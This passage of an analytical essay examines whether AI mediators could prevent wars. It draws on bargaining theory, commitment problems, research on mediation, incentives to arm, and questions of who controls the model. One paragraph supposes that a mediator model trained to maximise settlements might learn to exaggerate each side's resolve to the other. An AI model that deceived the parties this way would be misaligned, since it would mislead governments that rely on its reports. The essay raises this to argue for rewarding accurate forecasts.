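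Surrogate goals might be easier to check. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an agent that treats a threat against something its owner doesn't value exactly like a real threat. An extortionist can then gain just as much by making the harmless threat, and the owner loses little if the extortionist carries it out. But the extortionist must believe that the agent will respond this way, and an extortionist that ignores the surrogate goal can still make the harmful threat.

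The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. One might accept only a lottery weighted by its estimate of who would win, while the other insists on even odds. If military strength is secret, they may have no shared estimate for setting the odds.

Macé and colleagues describe strategies that guarantee each party at least as much as it would get from the efficient deal it likes least, without requiring the parties to agree on one scheme. The guarantee assumes that the parties have no secrets, commit independently, can verify each other's commitments, and do not expect that using these strategies will make the other side bargain harder. Macé and colleagues believe that conditional disclosure could extend the result to parties with secrets.

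This guarantee rules out a war that both sides would find worse than giving in completely, such as one that would annihilate them both. It would not prevent the war between A and B, because each would rather fight than give up the whole prize.

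## Would hostile states use an AI mediator, and which wars could it prevent?

States sometimes fight even when neither has private information, and a mediator that only handles information cannot prevent those wars. How many wars an AI mediator could prevent therefore depends partly on how often private information is the cause.

### Wars that better information would not prevent

The main alternative cause of war is a commitment problem, in which one side would later have reason to break a deal. Suppose A would win a war today with probability 0.6 but next year with probability only 0.3, because B is growing stronger, and fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.1 in either year. War today is worth 0.5 to A. From next year on, B can limit A to 0.2, because A could get no more by fighting.

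If this year accounts for a tenth of the prize's total value, A can expect at most 0.28 from peace, even if B gives it everything this year (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2). So A attacks now. Both sides would prefer a lasting deal that gave A 0.55, but B can't bind itself to honour the deal once it is stronger. A mediator has no private information to uncover, because both sides already know all of this.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can explain several kinds of war, including attacks on rising rivals and fights over territory that would affect future strength. Powell accepts that private information matters, but thinks it explains long wars poorly. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. By then, the two sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength and resolve.

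Powell also thinks that private information gives an odd account of how the Second World War began. In the standard models, a state that learns exactly what its opponent will settle for always prefers to concede it, because war destroys lives and resources. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. But as Britain grew surer of those aims, it became less willing to accommodate them. Shortly before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". A mediator who had revealed Hitler's aims earlier might have made the war start sooner.

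Information may be least able to prevent the most destructive wars. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) draws on nine case studies and statistics on two centuries of wars between states to argue that wars caused by disagreement about strength tend to stay limited, because the fighting soon shows who was wrong. Wars caused by commitment problems have no such limit, because a state that attacks to stop its own decline may keep fighting even when the war goes badly, and its victim may conclude that only unconditional surrender will bring lasting peace.

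Private information may last longer than this account suggests. Wars create new secrets, such as plans for the next offensive, and battles may reveal little about how much suffering each side is willing to bear. Weisiger also cites the historian Geoffrey Blainey's finding that both sides were overoptimistic at the start of a great many wars. Some of that optimism may have come from poor judgement rather than secrets, but an accurate forecast might have helped either way.

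Experiments can separate private information from commitment problems more cleanly than history can. Every international crisis involves private information, so there are no crises without it for comparison (Quek 2013, *Rationalist Causes of War*). In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) had people bargain in a laboratory while the balance of power shifted between them. Conflict was much more common when they could not commit to a deal, but private information made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about crises in which power is stable, where private information might matter more.

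None of this work reliably estimates the share of wars that each cause explains. It does suggest that an AI mediator would be most useful early in a crisis, when the balance of power is fairly stable and each side is unsure what the other would fight for.

Competition over advanced AI doesn't fit that description. The first state to build far more capable AI might gain a lasting military advantage, for example by finding a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. It could promise in advance not to exploit that advantage, but nobody could hold it to the promise afterwards. Its rivals might therefore see a reason to attack while they still could.

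Private information adds to the danger, because satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which programs it runs. A mediator could reduce that uncertainty, but it could also start a war by confirming that one side was close to success. Inspections that showed whether each side was keeping to an agreed limit would address the commitment problem more directly, if the other side could respond to a violation in time.

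### How well does international mediation work?

Third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 1996, according to a count that Fey and Ramsay cite. They most often carried information and proposals between the two sides. Fewer have had the power to control the agenda, offer rewards or threaten punishment.

Researchers disagree about how much mediators achieve. William Dixon linked mediation in general with peaceful settlement, but Fey and Ramsay later used the same data and found no benefit from mediators who only passed on information. The answer also depends on what counts as success, since by one measure a mediator who secures a ceasefire has succeeded even if the fighting resumes a month later.

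Comparing disputes that had a mediator with those that did not can make mediators look harmful even when they help, because states often call for a mediator only after their own talks have failed. Suppose that 80% of easy disputes and 20% of hard ones would end peacefully without help, and that a mediator adds 10 percentage points to either figure. If four in five mediated disputes are hard and four in five unmediated disputes are easy, 42% of the mediated disputes end peacefully, compared with 68% of the unmediated ones.

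The distortion can also make mediators look more effective than they are, if they avoid hopeless cases to protect their reputations. An AI mediator would be cheap enough to try in disputes too minor to send a diplomat to, so its success rate could look better than a human mediator's even if it was no more effective.

### Why a biased mediator can be easier to believe

A mediator with its own information can help where relying on the parties' claims would fail, but only if the parties believe the mediator. Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that they may find a biased mediator more believable than a neutral one.

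In the first worked example, A thinks B is equally likely to be tough or soft, so it demands 0.9 and there is a 50% risk of war. Suppose a mediator has its own intelligence on B that is right 90% of the time. If A believed the mediator, it would demand 0.65 on hearing that B was tough and 0.9 on hearing that B was soft.

A mediator that cares only about peace will always say that B is tough, because the lower demand never leads to war and the higher one might, even when the intelligence suggests that B is soft. A knows this, so it ignores the mediator and demands 0.9.

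A mediator that shares A's interests will tell the truth. If its intelligence suggests that B is soft, the high demand brings A 0.86 on average, which is better than the 0.65 it can get safely. If its intelligence suggests that B is tough, the high demand would bring A only 0.54 on average. A can therefore believe this mediator when it advises restraint. The risk of war falls from 50% to 5%, and A's average payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.755. B loses nothing, because a tough B still gets 0.35 and a soft B sometimes gets better terms when the mediator mistakes it for a tough one.

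This would not work if the mediator were too biased. If it stood to gain more than about 0.12 of the prize from the war, it would say that B was soft regardless of what its intelligence suggested.

Credibility may also come from sources other than bias. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd) finds that a mediator who wants to keep a reputation for honesty can be credible despite a limited amount of bias or a lack of interest in the issue. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* (Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues) argues that democracies make more credible mediators because their news media are more likely to expose a deception.

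### The Gates mission and AI forecasts

In 1990, the United States sent Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, to Pakistan and India during a crisis that many feared would lead to war. Gates shared findings from American intelligence and war games about what a war would do to each country. His message, in the words of the political scientist Devin Hagerty, was that "war would be to neither side's advantage", and the crisis ended without one.

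Fey and Ramsay treat this as a classic case of a mediator who brought his own information. Their theorem about secret costs of war does not cover him, because he did not depend on what either government chose to tell him. But the United States also had influence over both governments, so we can't tell from this case how much the information mattered.

An AI system that made its own forecasts might play a similar role. But under Fey and Ramsay's condition, the mediator must have information the parties could not get for themselves. If both governments can run the same model on the same news reports and satellite images, its forecast in theory gives them no new information, though in practice it might still correct an error of judgement. To do what Gates did, the system would need access to secret intelligence, and few states with better intelligence than the parties would share it.

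A developer that trained a mediator model to secure as many agreements as possible would recreate Kydd's problem. The model might learn to exaggerate each side's resolve to the other, and the parties would be right to discount its claims. A better design would reward the model for accurate forecasts, whether or not the parties settled. Both governments could then test it on past crises that were not in its training data, which they couldn't do with a human mediator.

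Kydd's argument also suggests that a government might accept unwelcome advice more readily from its own AI system than from a neutral one. If each side's system independently advised compromise, the two governments might settle without agreeing on a mediator, although neither system would have access to the other side's private information.

### Can the prospect of peace talks encourage arming?

The comparisons so far take each side's strength as given. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2017) adds an earlier stage to the model of the two rivals of unknown strength, in which each side secretly decides whether to buy the weapons that would make it strong. The prospect of talks can affect that decision because arming carries a risk of war, and talks can change that risk.

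Suppose weapons cost 0.125 of the prize, and war again shrinks the prize to 0.7. Without talks, the two sides state their demands simultaneously. An armed side demands 0.7 and an unarmed one 0.3, and they split anything left over equally, so they fight only if both are armed. In equilibrium, the gain from arming must equal its cost, since otherwise both sides would arm or neither would. This happens when each side arms with probability 1/2. An armed side then has a 50% chance of war, and the overall risk of war is 25%.

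Now suppose that direct talks would settle one in ten disputes between strong rivals. There would be fewer wars if the number of strong parties stayed the same. But the talks also make arming less dangerous, so more parties arm, until a strong party again has a 50% chance of war. That happens when 56% of parties arm (0.56 × 0.9 ≈ 0.5). The overall risk of war then rises to 28%, because there are more strong parties and each is as likely to fight as before.

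A confidential mediator has the opposite effect. Under the best rule, a strong party gets no more than it could expect from fighting. A weak party does better than in direct talks because its strong rival sometimes accepts an equal split. Being weak is therefore less of a disadvantage, so fewer parties arm.

The table gives the results for these numbers. The last two rows extend the model to cases where a party can prove its strength, which Meirowitz and colleagues leave for future research.

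| Arrangement | Chance that a party arms | Chance of war | Value left for both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% | 0.80 |
| Direct talks | 56% | 28% | 0.78 |
| Confidential mediator, claims unchecked | 44% | 16% | 0.84 |
| Confidential mediator, claims checked | 33% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Public proof of strength | 100% | 0% | 0.75 |

Letting the two sides publicly prove their strength guarantees peace but leaves them worst off. A strong party that can prove its strength always gets 0.2 more than a weak one would in the same position, which is more than the weapons cost. This creates a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides arm and then split the prize equally, as they could have done without weapons. AI systems that made every state's military strength visible might have the same effect. A mediator that checked strength in confidence could avoid it by giving strong parties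 the least they would accept.

Meirowitz and colleagues proved that a mediator that tries only to settle the current dispute does as well as one also designed to discourage arming, as long as neither mediator has money or information of its own. To stop weak parties from posing as strong, the mediator already has to keep the rewards of strength low, which also reduces the incentive to arm.

The result for direct talks holds when weapons are neither too cheap nor too expensive, and it depends on each side arming in secret. Meirowitz and colleagues do not test it against data on military spending. The mediator must also be able to walk out, but they show that a small chance of a later deal does no harm, because the mediator can compensate by walking out more often. They interviewed Gianluca Esposito, a Council of Europe official who had taken part in several international mediations, some related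 to the Bosnian war. He confirmed that mediators understand the value of a credible threat to walk out.

### Agreeing on a mediator

Proposing a mediator can make a state look weak, even if both sides would benefit from one. In the example of the two rivals, a weak state does better with the confidential mediator and a strong state does better with direct talks, so a state that argues for the mediator gives its rival a reason to think it is weak.

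Kim (2014), in *Endogenous Choice of a Mediator*, studies how two parties who already know their own strength choose between mediators. Each mediator has a different rule for when to make peace and when to let the parties fight. Weak parties prefer more peaceful mediators, while strong parties prefer less peaceful ones. Kim looks for a mediator that would survive a vote against any alternative, given what each side would learn from the other's vote.

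Only one mediator passes this test, and it is the least peaceful of those that are efficient once the parties know their strength. In some cases, the parties could have chosen a mediator that always kept the peace, but they end up with one that lets every unequal pair fight, because neither wants to look weak by asking for a more peaceful one. Kim arrives at the same mediator in a separate analysis, based on what a fair compromise between strong and weak types would look like.

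States could avoid this by choosing a mediator before they know how strong they will be in a given dispute. Members of the World Trade Organization accept its procedures when they join, and they brought 427 disputes to it between 1995 and 2011, as Meirowitz and colleagues note. A treaty could similarly name an AI mediator and start a session automatically whenever either side mobilised its forces, so that neither had to ask for mediation. But states know more about their long-term military strength than about their future trade disputes, so a strong state might refuse to sign.

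*Biased Mediation* finds that when the parties to a dispute are very uncertain about each other, they will accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too great. Once accepted, that mediator can be as effective as an unbiased one.

### Who would control the model?

The state where an AI company is based may be able to withdraw a mediator during a crisis. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the episode that October. The order had nothing to do with mediation, but it shows that the US government can force the withdrawal of a leading American model at short notice. An outage of the same length, 19 days, would have covered more than half of the July 1914 crisis.

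A state in dispute with the United States would therefore be unwise to depend on an American company's model, and the United States would have the same concern about a Chinese one. The risk is smaller if the country that controls the model has no stake in the dispute, or wants both sides to settle. India and Pakistan accepted Gates's visit even though he represented a foreign government with interests of its own.

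With an openly available model, each side could keep a copy that no foreign government could withdraw. They would still need to agree on where to run the session and on hardware that both trusted. A neutral country or an international organisation could host it, but would need its own chips and engineers. The best open models are also some months behind the best closed ones, which hardly matters for a mediator that only applies a short table of rules and a random draw, but matters more if it has to read evidence or draft a treaty.

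Diplomats have begun to explore more modest uses of AI. In 2025, NPR reported that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was developing a system to help negotiators find possible areas of agreement over the war in Ukraine. The system drew on past peace treaties and news reports about each side's position. A system like this can suggest terms that negotiators have overlooked, and one side can use it without the other's consent. But it relies on public information, so it can't reveal what either government is hiding.
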